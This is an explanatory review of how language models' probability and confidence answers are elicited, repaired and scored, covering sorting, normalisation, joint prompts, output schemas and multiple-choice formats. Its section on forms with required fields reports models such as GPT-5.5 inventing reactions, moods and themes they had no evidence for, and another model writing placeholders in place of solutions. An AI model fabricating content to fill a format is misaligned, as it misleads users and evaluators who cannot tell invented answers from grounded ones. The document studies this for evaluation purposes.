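The two repairs give different probabilities for the range between 10 and 20. The chance of landing there is the chance of exceeding 10 minus the chance of exceeding 20. In the original answers it is minus 10%, which is meaningless. After isotonic regression it is zero, and after sorting it is 10%. Neither figure appears in the model's answers, yet someone using the repaired forecast could reasonably take it as the model's estimate for that range.

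Both methods also hide how bad the original answers were. Isotonic regression gives 55%, 55% and 20% whether the first two answers were 50% and 60% or 10% and 100%. Sorting gives the same result for all six orders of the same three numbers, including the reverse, 20%, 50% and 60%. The reversed order suggests that the model misread the question and gave the chance of staying below each threshold. If so, the intended chances of exceeding the thresholds were 80%, 50% and 40%. An evaluator who noticed this could correct the answers, but sorting would change them to 60%, 50% and 20%, which looks plausible but is wrong. Isotonic regression would give 43% three times, which at least looks odd.

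### Crossing quantiles

Statisticians have faced the same problem for decades when estimating percentiles of a quantity such as earnings, where 70% of people earn less than the 70th percentile. A common approach fits a separate equation for each percentile, which resembles eliciting each probability separately. The estimate for the 80th percentile can then fall below the one for the 70th, a problem called quantile crossing.

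Chernozhukov, Fernández-Val and Galichon (2007), in *Quantile and Probability Curves Without Crossing*, proposed sorting the estimates and proved that this never moves the curve further from the true one, by any of a standard family of distance measures. The theorem holds for any sample size and any estimation method, so it also applies to a language model's answers.

Two answers are enough to see why it works. Let the true chances be a and b, with a larger than b, and let the model state x and y in the wrong order, with x smaller than y. Swapping x and y reduces the sum of squared errors by:

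2 × (y − x) × (a − b)

Swapping two probabilities that are in the wrong order always reduces the sum of their squared errors against the true chances, because the true chance of exceeding the higher threshold is lower. If the true chances of exceeding 10 and 20 are 70% and 40%, sorting forecasts of 50% and 60% into 60% and 50% reduces the sum from 0.08 to 0.02.

The formula also shows how small the benefit can be. If the true chances for the three thresholds are 95%, 90% and 80%, sorting reduces the squared error only from about 0.65 to 0.64. The second answer gets worse, moving from 60% to 50% when the truth is 90%, because the theorem applies to the whole curve, not to each point. The sorted forecast is still very inaccurate, and it no longer contains the reversal that would have made a reader suspicious.

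Isotonic regression has a similar guarantee. Chernozhukov and colleagues prefer sorting when the true curve is steep, because isotonic regression averages reversed values into a flat stretch. In a simulation modelled on data about Vietnam veterans' earnings, sorting reduced the estimation error by up to 14% and beat isotonic regression by up to four percentage points, but in many of the comparisons the two methods were within a point of each other. Averaging should do better when the true probabilities are nearly equal.

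Chernozhukov and colleagues recommend looking for the cause of the crossing before repairing it, even though the theorem seems to favour repair. One cause is sampling error, which shrinks as the data grow. The other is that the equations are too simple to describe the data, in which case the curve would still be out of order with unlimited data. They call the second kind of crossing "a rather obvious sign of specification error", and advise researchers to use more flexible equations and reject those that fail a test of monotonicity.

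Their test uses the repair to check whether sampling error could explain a reversal. The researcher draws a band around the original curve to show its statistical uncertainty, then sorts the curve. If the sorted curve leaves the band at any point, the reversal is too large to blame on sampling error. In the earnings data, the sorted curve for non-veterans stayed inside the band, so they concluded that sampling error had probably caused the reversal.

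The residual is the difference between the original and repaired answers, and an evaluator of language models could use it in the same way. Asking each question several times shows how much the answers vary. If they typically vary by ten points, a single reversal from 50% to 60% means little, but if they vary by one point, the model has a persistent contradiction. The size of the residual also depends on the repair method. For the three thresholds, isotonic regression moves two answers by five points each and sorting moves them by ten, so a residual is informative only if the evaluator also names the method.

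A forecasting platform can also reject incoherent answers. Metaculus, whose users include AI forecasting bots, requires the probabilities in a multiple-choice forecast to add up to one. For a numerical question, a forecaster normally submits 201 points on a cumulative curve, which gives the probability that the answer is at or below each value. Each point must be at least 0.00005 higher than the one before. The site returns an error for an invalid forecast, so the bot's software must make any repair before submission, and the original answers are preserved only if the bot's operator saves them. The documentation advises adding "a small uniform component" to the curve, which makes flat stretches rise slightly but would not correct a large drop.

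These rules are stricter than coherence. A flat stretch on the curve means that the forecaster rules out a range of values, which is coherent. In a bug report for its bot-building toolkit, Metaculus describes a forecast that failed with the message "Percentiles must be in strictly increasing order" after the same value appeared several times in a row. In the same report, Metaculus discusses a question about how many nations had joined a treaty, where the answer was obviously 12. A forecaster could sensibly give 12 for every percentile, but an early version of the code put the probability on 11 instead. An evaluator who counted such errors as contradictions would penalise some bots for being confident.

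### Using the total to correct overconfidence

Normalisation can also make use of a contradiction. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* introduces DINCO (Distractor-Normalized Coherence), a method based on the idea that models are suggestible. A model that has no information about the actor Kang Ji-hwan might report 60% confidence that he was born in 1980 and also 60% confidence that he was born in 1990, because each question mentions a particular year. DINCO separately elicits the model's confidence in its own answer and in each of several rival answers ("distractors"), then uses the total to estimate how suggestible the model is on that question.

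The method assumes that stated confidence equals an underlying confidence multiplied by a bias, β, and that β is about the same for all rival answers to a question because they draw on the same knowledge. If the underlying confidences add up to one, the stated ones must add up to β. Dividing by the total then recovers the underlying confidence:

normalised confidence = f(a) / β

β = max(1, f(a) + Σ f(d) × u(d) × k(d)), summed over the rival answers d

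Here f(a) is the model's confidence in its own answer and f(d) is its confidence in a rival. The weights u and k come from a small language model that compares the meanings of sentences. u shrinks when several rivals mean the same thing, and k shrinks when a rival doesn't contradict the main answer. Without these weights, the method would treat agreement with a paraphrase as a contradiction.

DINCO always divides by at least 1, so it never raises low confidence. It would reduce three answers with 90% confidence each to a third each, as ordinary normalisation does, but would leave three answers at 5% unchanged, because the list may not include anything the model considers true.

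In one example, the researchers asked GPT-4.1 how many years Mohamed Abdelaziz Djaït served as Mufti of Tunisia. The model answered 17, with 85% confidence. When asked about other answers, it was 90% confident in 11 years, 78% in eight, and 90% in three, the correct answer. The weighted total was 6.19, so DINCO reduced the model's confidence in its original answer to 14%.

To test whether a model's total confidence across candidate answers is related to correctness, the researchers gave Qwen3-8B 1,000 trivia questions with ten candidates each. They measured confidence in each candidate by asking the model whether it was correct and comparing the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next token. The total was higher, on average, for questions the model got wrong, but the two groups overlapped. Some wrong answers had totals near zero, and many correct answers had totals above one. The researchers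 note that an educated guess can often be right even when the model is uncertain.

The full method averages the normalised confidence with self-consistency, the share of repeated answers that agree with the main one. The researchers used five rivals and five repeated answers per question. The table separates the effect of normalisation from that of the full method. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and the share of correct answers, calculated over ten confidence bands, so lower is better. The ranking score (AUC) is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The first five rows use trivia questions from TriviaQA, and the last two use SimpleQA, a harder set of factual questions.

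| Model | Calibration error: stated | Normalised | DINCO | Ranking score: stated | Normalised | DINCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.387 | 0.084 | 0.177 | 0.720 | 0.806 | 0.835 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.189 | 0.168 | 0.044 | 0.826 | 0.845 | 0.864 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.300 | 0.218 | 0.121 | 0.702 | 0.791 | 0.817 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.240 | 0.171 | 0.097 | 0.817 | 0.853 | 0.879 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.153 | 0.194 | 0.065 | 0.862 | 0.880 | 0.863 |
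| GPT-4.1 | 0.547 | 0.164 | 0.089 | 0.644 | 0.729 | 0.786 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.409 | 0.105 | 0.088 | 0.617 | 0.662 | 0.762 |

Normalisation alone reduced the calibration error for six of the seven models, but these models were all overconfident, so almost any method that lowers confidence would have helped. The ranking scores are more informative. If every question had the same total, dividing by it would change neither the order of the answers nor the ranking score. The score rose for all seven models, so the size of the contradiction must carry information about which answers are wrong that is missing from the model's confidence in its own answer.

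These gains depend on choosing genuine rivals. Without the weights, the normalised confidence for Qwen3-8B had a calibration error of 0.358 and a ranking score of 0.778, both worse than the model's plain stated confidence. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* reports less success with mechanical normalisation, in which the model lists possible answers with its confidence in each and researchers rescale the numbers afterwards. This helped only on difficult tasks, such as medical reasoning, and often made the model's confidence worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, especially on questions without a fixed set of options. A possible reason is that a model that lists all the candidates together has less opportunity to contradict itself, so the total of its confidences is less informative.

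Normalisation can also correct too much. For Qwen3-32B, it improved the ranking score but raised the calibration error from 0.153 to 0.194. When asked what Carla keeps in her cello case in the film *The Living Daylights*, Qwen3-8B answered "A gun" with 100% confidence, and the reference answer was "A machine gun". But it was also 100% confident in "A bomb" and 99% confident in "A jar of pickles", so normalisation cut its confidence in a nearly perfect answer to 17%.

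Later work complicates the explanation that normalisation improves calibration because of the total of the confidences. *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (Hedna, Strich and colleagues, 2026) uses rival answers to train small models to report better-calibrated confidence. Its version of normalisation replaces each confidence P with exp(P/τ), where τ is a constant chosen for each model, and then divides by the sum of these values. Adding the same amount to every confidence doesn't change the result, so three answers at 90% each again become a third each, as do three at 5%. This still reduced the calibration error of Llama 3.2-3B from 0.161 to 0.065 on 2,000 questions.

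Comparing an answer with its rivals can therefore improve calibration even when normalisation discards the overall level of confidence. But part of this gain may come from a cap on the normalised score. With four rivals and τ = 0.7, the value used for this model, the score can't exceed about 51%, even if the model assigns 100% to its answer and 0% to every rival.

None of these results shows that models have a coherent underlying confidence that suggestibility distorts. The formula can improve calibration even if they don't, as long as larger totals tend to accompany wrong answers. The DINCO paper uses words such as "believes" as shorthand for a model's ability to produce language like that of a person who believes something.

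### Discarding the divisor or reporting it

DINCO uses the contradiction to calculate its result, but the contradiction isn't visible in that result. A normalised confidence of 14% could come from a model that gave its answer 85% and the alternatives another 534%, or from one that gave its answer 14% and nothing else more than a few percent. Someone deciding whether to rely on the answer may not care which, since 14% is too low in either case. The difference matters to an evaluator because the first model would mislead anyone who asked it directly, while the second would express its uncertainty.

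Reporting β as well would separate the two cases, but β is hard to interpret without knowing how the researchers obtained it. The total can be higher when there are more rivals, and it also depends on how the question is asked. When the researchers asked GPT-4.1 the Mufti question again and had it give its confidence as a percentage, it answered two years with 100% confidence. It then gave at least 80% to every other whole number from one to ten, for a weighted total of 9.56 instead of 6.19. To compare models by their totals, an evaluator would have to use the same number of rivals and the same wording for each model, and keep the individual answers so that others can check whether the rivals were incompatible.

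## Does asking related questions together make the answers more trustworthy?

Normalisation and sorting repair answers after the model has given them. An evaluator can also prevent most contradictions by asking related questions in one prompt (joint elicitation), so that the model sees them all before it answers. In Andrews and Sarkar's stock forecasts, this removed nearly all the incoherence, but it is much less clear that the forecasts improved.

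GPT-OSS-120B answered the fourteen questions in three different groupings. Some prompts paired an event with its opposite, which lowered the arbitrage profit compared with asking each question separately. Others paired events where neither implied the other, which raised the profit. Five of these seven pairs overlapped and two were mutually exclusive. One prompt listed all fourteen events in random order, and the profit fell to about the level that rounding alone would produce. A second question in the prompt therefore seems to help when a simple rule connects the two answers, as with an event and its opposite, but it doesn't help by itself.

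Random variation doesn't explain the contradictions that disappeared when the questions were asked together, since GPT-OSS-120B nearly always gave the same answer each time it was asked a question separately. Averaging repeated answers can't make coherence worse, because any set of bets that guarantees a profit against the averages would earn the same profit, on average, against the individual runs. But averaging removes only the contradictions that come from random variation.

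Chance matters more in some other systems. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) tested a GPT-5.1 forecaster that searches the web before answering, and measured how far its probabilities for an event and its opposite were from adding up to 100%. Averaging ten runs cut the squared error by 76%, but by only 21% for lists of three or more rival outcomes. Averaging ten independent runs removes nine-tenths of the random part of the squared error, so chance accounted for roughly 85% of the error for opposites but only about a quarter for longer lists. A persistent bias towards 50%, which Zhu and Griffiths proposed, would produce this pattern because it cancels out for two opposites but not for three or more rivals.

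### Better judgment or better arithmetic?

Joint answers might be more coherent because a list of related events leads the model to consider possibilities it would otherwise overlook. If so, the joint answers are its better judgment. Alternatively, the model may just be making the numbers on the page add up, and people who ask one question at a time would still get contradictory answers.

The arithmetic is easy here because ten of the fourteen events just combine two or three of the four basic ranges. If a model gives the four ranges 15%, 35%, 30% and 20%, it can find the rest by addition, such as 50% for a return below zero and 65% for one between −1 and 1. The result is coherent however the model chose the first four numbers. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* makes a similar objection to showing a model several candidate answers at once. The model can make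 its confidences add up with simple arithmetic, so an evaluator can no longer tell whether they would have been coherent without it.

The two explanations predict different results in three tests:

- **Accuracy.** If the model reasons better, its joint answers should be more accurate. The gain should also be larger than the gain from mechanically repairing its separate answers, which can improve the Brier score without any reasoning. If the model only does arithmetic, there should be no such extra gain, and a mistake in an early answer may spread to the rest.
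- **Rewording and regrouping.** Better judgment should give an event about the same probability however the evaluator words the question and whatever other events are in the prompt. Arithmetic would produce answers that fit together within each prompt but change from one grouping to another.
- **Agreement with separate answers.** If joint answers reflect better judgment, a model that gets a single question should move towards its joint answer when it first thinks through the related events. Arithmetic gives no reason to expect this. Neither explanation predicts that a joint prompt will change the answers in a later, separate session, because the model normally can't see the earlier one.

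Andrews and Sarkar report only the arbitrage profit for each grouping, which isn't enough to distinguish between the explanations. But they asked about the same events alone, in pairs and in the full list, so they could use their data to check how much each answer changed and which version was closest to the actual returns.

### Are joint answers more accurate?

In the most direct comparison, separate answers were usually more accurate than answers given together. In *Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization*, Nafar, Venable and colleagues (2025) asked eight models to estimate the probabilities in 80 published Bayesian networks, such as the chance of lung cancer in a smoker. A Bayesian network is a diagram of how events influence each other, with a table of probabilities for each event. Each model made its estimates in two ways. It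 gave the probabilities of all possible outcomes in a single reply, and it also estimated each outcome in a separate query. The researchers then rescaled the separate estimates to add up to 1. For every model except DeepSeek-V3, the separate estimates were typically closer to the published figures.

Both versions told the model to explain its reasoning first, so the joint prompts gave it a chance to reason across the outcomes. Nafar and colleagues point out that each number in a joint reply depends on the numbers before it, so an early mistake can affect the others. With two outcomes, normalising the separate answers also works much like averaging two attempts, while the joint version gets only one. If a model gives one outcome 70% and the only alternative 40%, normalisation gives the first outcome about 64%, which is between the 70% from the first query and the 60% implied by the second.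 The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do better with joint prompts.

Results are mixed on whether asking about several factual answers together improves the calibration of a model's confidence in them. The distractor study found that confidences elicited separately and then normalised were better calibrated than those from a joint prompt. *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) describes earlier work in which GPT-4 gave either one answer with a probability or four answers with a probability for each. Giving four answers improved calibration on two sets of questions and worsened it on a third.

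*Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* offers some support for the reasoning explanation. Calibration became notably worse when the researchers stopped requiring the model to make its probabilities add up to 100%. Rescaling the probabilities afterwards sometimes gave even better calibration, so the calibration benefit may come simply from the probabilities adding up to 100%. But rescaling often made right and wrong answers harder to tell apart, so the model seems to do more than arithmetic when it distributes the 100% itself.

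Yuan and colleagues directly tested whether a model can improve its forecasts by comparing them. For each of 1,587 forecasting questions on topics such as economics and sport, they had Claude Opus 4.7 write related questions, making groups of about seven. Their GPT-5.1 forecaster answered every question separately, and they then tried several ways of revising the answers. The table shows the change from the original forecasts, so negative numbers are improvements. "Totals" covers probabilities that should add up to 100%, and "order" covers events that imply one another.

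| Method | Brier score | Violations: totals | Violations: order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of ten separate runs | −6.6% | −41.5% | −53.5% |
| Nearest coherent answers | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1 sees the related forecasts and the rules they must obey | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1 sees the related forecasts and the reasoning behind them | −5.8% | −18.3% | −2.2% |
| Small trained model sees forecasts and reasoning | −9.3% | −86.1% | −82.5% |
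| The same, without the reasoning | −2.7% | −81.7% | −79.4% |
| The same, with ten runs of one question instead of related questions | −8.9% | −57.8% | −49.8% |

When GPT-5.1 had to reconcile the forecasts, it removed every contradiction but made the forecasts less accurate. It did worse than the nearest-point method, which uses no judgment. This fits the arithmetic explanation well. When GPT-5.1 instead saw the reasoning behind each forecast, accuracy improved but most of the contradictions remained. The two prompts also differed in other ways, since only the first listed the rules and required the answers to follow them.

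Yuan and colleagues use an election to explain why the reasoning matters. Suppose a forecaster gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least one percentage point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five. The nearest coherent answers are 45% for both. If the true chances are 50% and 40%, this change improves both forecasts, but if they are 40% and 30%, it replaces a correct 40% with 45%. The numbers don't show which forecast to change, but the reasoning might, for example if one forecast was based only on the party's internal politics and the other only on the economy and the polls.

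The last three rows of the table are for a small Qwen model that the researchers trained to revise the forecasts. Most of its gain in accuracy disappeared without the reasoning. The related questions mattered much less. When the model read ten attempts at a single question instead, its accuracy was about the same, with no statistically significant difference. So the model seems to have gained accuracy mainly from reading more evidence and argument, while comparing related events mostly improved coherence.

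### Do joint answers depend on the format?

In *Elicitation Matters*, Lei and Cooper (2026) compared separate and joint questions about curves instead of probabilities. They gave six models two points on a curve, told them whether it was bell-shaped or S-shaped, and asked for its height at other positions, either one position per prompt or all of them in a single reply. They repeated each version 50 times.

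The heights in a joint reply were more consistent with each other but less faithful to the prompt. For each predicted height, Lei and Cooper checked whether any curve of the stated shape could go through it and both of the given points, and fewer of the joint predictions passed. Each height in a joint reply depends on the earlier ones, so the list can stay consistent while moving away from the data. A model could also assign high probabilities to the digits it wrote in a joint reply and then produce a different curve in the next run. This is close to what the arithmetic explanation predicts.

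Joint questions also made the models' uncertainty harder to see. Some prompts included a warning that many curves would fit the two points. With separate questions, this warning made the predictions spread out more where the points left the most room for doubt, but it had much less effect with joint questions.

These differences affected a practical task in which the models' predictions guided a search for the best settings. Separate predictions led to better results on a standard test function, faster early progress in tuning a program that predicts house prices, and the best battery designs. But the models in all these experiments answered without written reasoning, which the reasoning explanation relies on. Lei and Cooper's results are therefore strong evidence against trusting quick joint answers, but weaker evidence about models that think before they answer.

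*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) compared separate and joint forecasts from reasoning models. The researchers wrote 30 sets of related questions about future events, such as whether a Spider-Man film would score at least 95% on the review site Rotten Tomatoes. Ten sets tested each of three rules: equivalent descriptions of an event should get the same probability, the probabilities of rival outcomes should add up to 100%, and an event should be at least as probable as any narrower event it includes. When each question was asked in a separate chat, more than half of the sets contained a contradiction for almost every combination of model and rule. Asking the questions in one chat reduced contradictions to 10% of the sets for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to a single set for Gemma 4 31B.

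Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the rules of probability but have no lasting representation shared between conversations. They didn't measure accuracy, so we don't know whether the answers given in a single chat are better forecasts. For instance, a model can pass the test on equivalent descriptions by repeating the number it gave a moment earlier. The experiment shows that a model can be almost fully coherent within one chat and still often contradict itself across several.

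### Which protocol suits which use

If people will ask a system one question at a time, an evaluator should do the same, to test the answers that users will get. GPT-OSS-120B would get an almost perfect score on the joint test, even though two people who asked it different questions about the same stock could receive contradictory forecasts.

Joint questions are the right test for a system that receives whole panels of related questions, such as one that fills in every range of a forecast for a risk report. The test panels should resemble the ones the system will receive. Loosely related pairs made GPT-OSS-120B less coherent, so a good result on all fourteen questions would not carry over to a tool that asks two at a time. Arithmetic alone can produce a low arbitrage profit, so the evaluator should judge the forecasts by their accuracy once the outcomes are known. Until then, the evaluator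 can put the same event in different panels to check whether its probability depends on the other questions in the prompt.

Chat assistants need both tests, since someone may ask a follow-up question in the same conversation or start a new one the next day.

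## What do schemas and fixed answer options remove from a model's answer?

Schemas and fixed answer options mostly remove hedges, refusals and replies that the evaluator didn't anticipate. A joint prompt changes how several answers fit together, but schemas and fixed options restrict each answer separately and don't make them agree. Andrews and Sarkar requested all their stock forecasts as JSON, a standard text format for passing data between programs, and the forecasts that contradicted each other were all valid replies. An ordinary JSON schema can limit a number to a range, but it can't require two numbers to add up to a third.

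### How blocking tokens changes an answer

A language model writes one token at a time. Constrained decoding changes how the software picks each one:

1. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next.
2. The software works out which tokens the schema allows at this point and sets the probability of all the others to zero. This is called masking.
3. It divides the remaining probabilities by their total, so that they add up to one.
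4. It picks a token from those that remain, adds it to the answer and starts again.

Suppose an evaluator asks whether a treatment is safe, and the model would answer "yes" with probability 0.03, "no" with probability 0.01 and "it depends" with probability 0.96, treating each answer as one token for simplicity. If the schema allows only "yes" and "no", the software divides both probabilities by their total, 0.04, and the model answers "yes" 75% of the time and "no" 25% of the time. A model that answered at those rates without the schema would produce the same record. As with normalised probabilities, the total is lost. An evaluator who saved it would know that the model rarely gives either permitted answer when it is free to say something else.

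Longer answers can change in stranger ways, because the software checks only whether the next token is legal. Imagine a schema that allows the verdicts "guilty" and "not guilty". Without the schema, a model starts its answer with "guilty" 40% of the time and with "not" 60% of the time. After "not", it usually writes "enough evidence" and continues with "guilty" in only 5% of cases. The software allows both opening words, but after "not" it allows only "guilty". With the schema, the model therefore answers "not guilty" 60% of the time instead of 3%, mostly in cases where it would otherwise have written "not enough evidence".

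Rescaling whole answers instead of single tokens would give 93% for "guilty" and 7% for "not guilty". Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) explain in *The Format Tax* that sampling exactly from this distribution is computationally infeasible, so researchers have developed approximations.

Evaluators also use this kind of rescaling to score answers without generating any text. On a multiple-choice test, the software can compare the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" as the next token and count the highest as the model's answer. A common measure of confidence, P(True), does the same with "yes" and "no" after asking the model whether a statement is correct:

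P(True) = P("yes") / (P("yes") + P("no"))

For the model that prefers to say "it depends", P(True) is 0.75, even though it would say "yes" only 3% of the time.

*My Answer is C* (2024) compared chat models' first-token scores with the answers they actually wrote, and found that the two often disagreed, especially on sensitive topics where the model was likely to refuse. *Look at the Text* (2024) found that the written answers were more accurate and less biased towards particular options. The advantage was larger for models whose written answers disagreed more often with their first-token scores. Both papers tested models from 2024 or earlier. First-token scoring suits newer reasoning models even less, because they write out their reasoning before they choose a letter.

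### Forms with no room for "I don't know"

Even without masking, a model may leave out a hedge because the schema has nowhere to put it. In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) gave thirteen models a social media post with its number of likes and replies, but without the text of any reply, and asked how people had reacted. This information is not enough to tell. The models answered in prose, in a JSON form where every field could be left empty or marked "insufficient evidence", and in a form that required a sentiment, a list of themes and a representative quote. The table shows how often they made up a reaction.

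| Model | Prose | Form with a way out | Form with required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Eight other open-weight models | 65–100% | 92–100% | 100% |

The effect of format is clearest in GPT-5.5. In prose, it almost always wrote that there was no information about the replies. When the form required an answer, it invented one every time, for example by reporting that opinion was "mixed" and listing three themes. An evaluator who saw only the completed forms could not tell these invented answers from ones based on real replies.

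Whether the model made up an answer also depended on the type of field. In a second test, GPT-5.5 filled in a form about a customer's phone call that nobody had transcribed. In all twenty cases, it made up the customer's mood, choosing from a fixed list. The quote field accepted any text, so the model wrote "no quote available" instead of making up a quote. When given the transcript, it filled in every field correctly.

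Most of the open-weight models usually invented a reaction in prose as well, so the schema explains little of their invention. Usman tested five of them with constrained decoding that always allowed "insufficient evidence" for the sentiment and let the themes and quote be left empty. None of the 203 non-empty replies, a few of which came from a sixth model, used any of these options. An "unknown" option therefore helps only if the model will choose it, which an evaluator can check with questions that have no answer.

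Claude Haiku's 0% has a different explanation. It refused to complete the required form in all forty trials and explained in prose why it couldn't. Opus did the same in 39 of 53 trials. Constrained decoding would have prevented these refusals, although Usman did not test the Claude models that way. Software that accepts only valid forms would treat them as errors.

### Does the format change the reasoning?

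A schema might also make a model reason worse and so reach a different answer. Researchers have argued about this since *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024) reported that format restrictions reduced accuracy on reasoning tasks, though they helped with classification. The company .txt, which makes constrained-decoding software, replied that poor prompts and unfair comparisons had caused most of the loss. *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs* (Dylan Castillo, 2024) confirmed the company's results for Llama 3 8B but not for GPT-4o-mini. On puzzles about shuffled objects, GPT-4o-mini scored 95% in prose and 90% with an enforced schema. With three worked examples in the prompt, it scored 93% in prose and 66% with the schema. On two other tasks, the format made little difference.

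Lee and colleagues separated the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it. They tested six open-weight models, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and logic puzzles, and used four formats, including JSON. Without extended reasoning, the models scored an average of 61.5% in free text and 57.3% when the prompt asked for a format. Enforcing the format through constrained decoding lowered the average to 55.7%, so the request accounted for most of the loss. But enforcement raised the share of replies in a valid format from 56% to 92%, which made them much easier to process.

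The small effect of enforcement makes sense because a model already writing JSON gives little probability to tokens that would break the format, so masking them changes little. Masking should matter more when the model would otherwise write something else. *The Hidden Cost of Structure* (Schall and de Melo, 2025) found evidence of this in the token probabilities of eleven models. Constraints pushed models away from natural language and towards structured text to which they assigned lower probability. Models with only basic training often benefited, but those trained to follow instructions often did worse on text-generation tasks, though their classification performance remained stable. Constrained decoding worked well only with adapted prompts and enough examples.

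Newer commercial models lost little or nothing in Lee and colleagues' tests. Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4-nano did slightly better on average when the prompt asked for a format. But GPT-5.4-nano's accuracy on mathematics fell by 59 percentage points when the software enforced XML, another structured format. The model sometimes filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of solving the problem. JSON did not cause this problem, perhaps because the model's training had concentrated on JSON.

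*Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) reports a much larger loss for Claude Haiku 4.5. The table shows accuracy on 100 difficult mathematics problems. For "detailed prose", the prompt asked for the same steps as the JSON version but let the model write them as ordinary text.

| Model | Free reasoning | Detailed prose | JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
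| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

Haiku lost 36 points in Fan's test but nothing in Lee and colleagues' tests, probably because the schemas were so different. Lee and colleagues used two fields, one for reasoning and one for the answer, and allowed long replies. Fan's schema also asked for the known values, an approach and a check of each step, and many of Haiku's replies were cut off at the length limit. The length limit doesn't explain all of the losses, since GPT-4o-mini still lost 28 points when Fan allowed replies four times as long.

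A format seems to lower accuracy most when it leaves no room for reasoning. In another of Fan's tests, GPT-4o-mini solved 60% of the problems in free text and 51% when the only requirement was valid JSON. It solved 10% when it had to submit its answer directly to a software tool, because it wrote almost no reasoning.

Very small models may be more sensitive to schema enforcement. Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, tested models with fewer than two billion parameters on simple puzzles. Enforcing a schema that contained only the answer raised the share of valid replies from 61.5% to 100%, but accuracy fell from 19.7% to 11.0%. In a separate test, a small Qwen model that turned meeting requests into calendar entries got 91.5% right when the prompt asked for JSON and 48% when the software enforced the schema. In one case, a 30-minute meeting became a valid entry for 180 minutes.

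Masking invalid tokens cannot easily explain the calendar result, because every entry was valid even without enforcement. The software may have imposed a stricter format than the schema requires, such as a fixed field order, or the two setups may have differed in some other way. An evaluator who compares formats therefore needs to record the software as well as the schema.

Not every study finds that output format has a general effect. In *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used causal inference to separate the effects of the format from those of the instructions. They tested GPT-4o on eight reasoning tasks and found that the format had no causal effect in 43 of 48 scenarios, although simple comparisons of scores had suggested gains in some cases and losses in others. In three of the remaining five, the instructions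 also influenced the results.

Reasoning before answering largely prevents the loss on reasoning tasks. When Lee and colleagues let the open-weight models think first, none lost more than about three points on average in any of the three subjects, compared with free-text answers that also followed thinking. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues found that the reasoning model o3 was less affected by format than GPT-4o. But asking for LaTeX, a format for scientific documents, lowered the quality of the models' writing by about 7 to 19 points even when they thought first. A judge model gave similar scores after the researchers removed the LaTeX commands, so the writing itself seems to have been worse.

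Models that don't reason first can answer in free text and then convert the answer to the required format in a second step. In Lee and colleagues' tests, this significantly improved accuracy over answering in one step in 42 of 72 comparisons and reduced it in two. Evaluators can also compare the original answer with the structured one.

Output format can change a model's answer even when the question has no wrong answer. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (Parikh, 2026) asked models to name any colour, fruit, tree and so on. Claude Fable 5 never chose cerulean as its colour in ordinary chat but always did in JSON. When the prompt was only "Pick a word", "serendipity" made up 41% of answers in chat and 64% in JSON. Requesting the schema had almost the same effect as enforcing it. An evaluator who collects answers in JSON may therefore conclude that different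 models agree more than they do in ordinary chat. Each model's own answers varied only slightly less between attempts in JSON than in chat.

### Multiple-choice and free-response tests

Fixed options also change what a knowledge test measures, because a model can recognise or guess an answer that it couldn't produce. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to choose the correct option without seeing the question. It scored 83% on a two-option version of TruthfulQA and 41% on MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge test where random guessing would score about 10%.

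This shows that the options contain clues, but not that models rely on them when they can also read the question. For stronger evidence, Chandak and colleagues removed the options and had models answer in their own words. A second model then checked whether each reply meant the same as the correct answer, a method they call answer matching.

One study measured how well different scoring methods agreed with a reliable judgment of the free responses, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. For a Qwen model's answers to hard mathematics problems, multiple choice scored 0.26 and answer matching scored 0.97. Most of the disagreements were questions that the model got right with options but wrong without them. Another method, in which the model judged each option separately as true or false, gave nearly the same overall accuracy as answer matching, about 50% compared with 52%.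 But its agreement was only 0.43, so it often gave credit for the wrong questions, which the average accuracy doesn't show.

On GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, accuracy fell by more than 20 points when the answer options were removed, and the ranking of models changed. This comparison includes only questions that have a single correct answer and are specific enough to answer without options. Applying these criteria to GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro excluded more than half of the questions and left a larger share in science and mathematics, so the drop may be larger or smaller in other subjects.

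Chandak and colleagues also noticed that models usually wrote longer replies to multiple-choice questions. A model would solve the problem, realize it had made a mistake because its result wasn't listed, and then try again or consider each option in turn. When someone asks the same question without options, the model can't catch its mistake this way. A record that contains only the final letter doesn't show that the first attempt failed.

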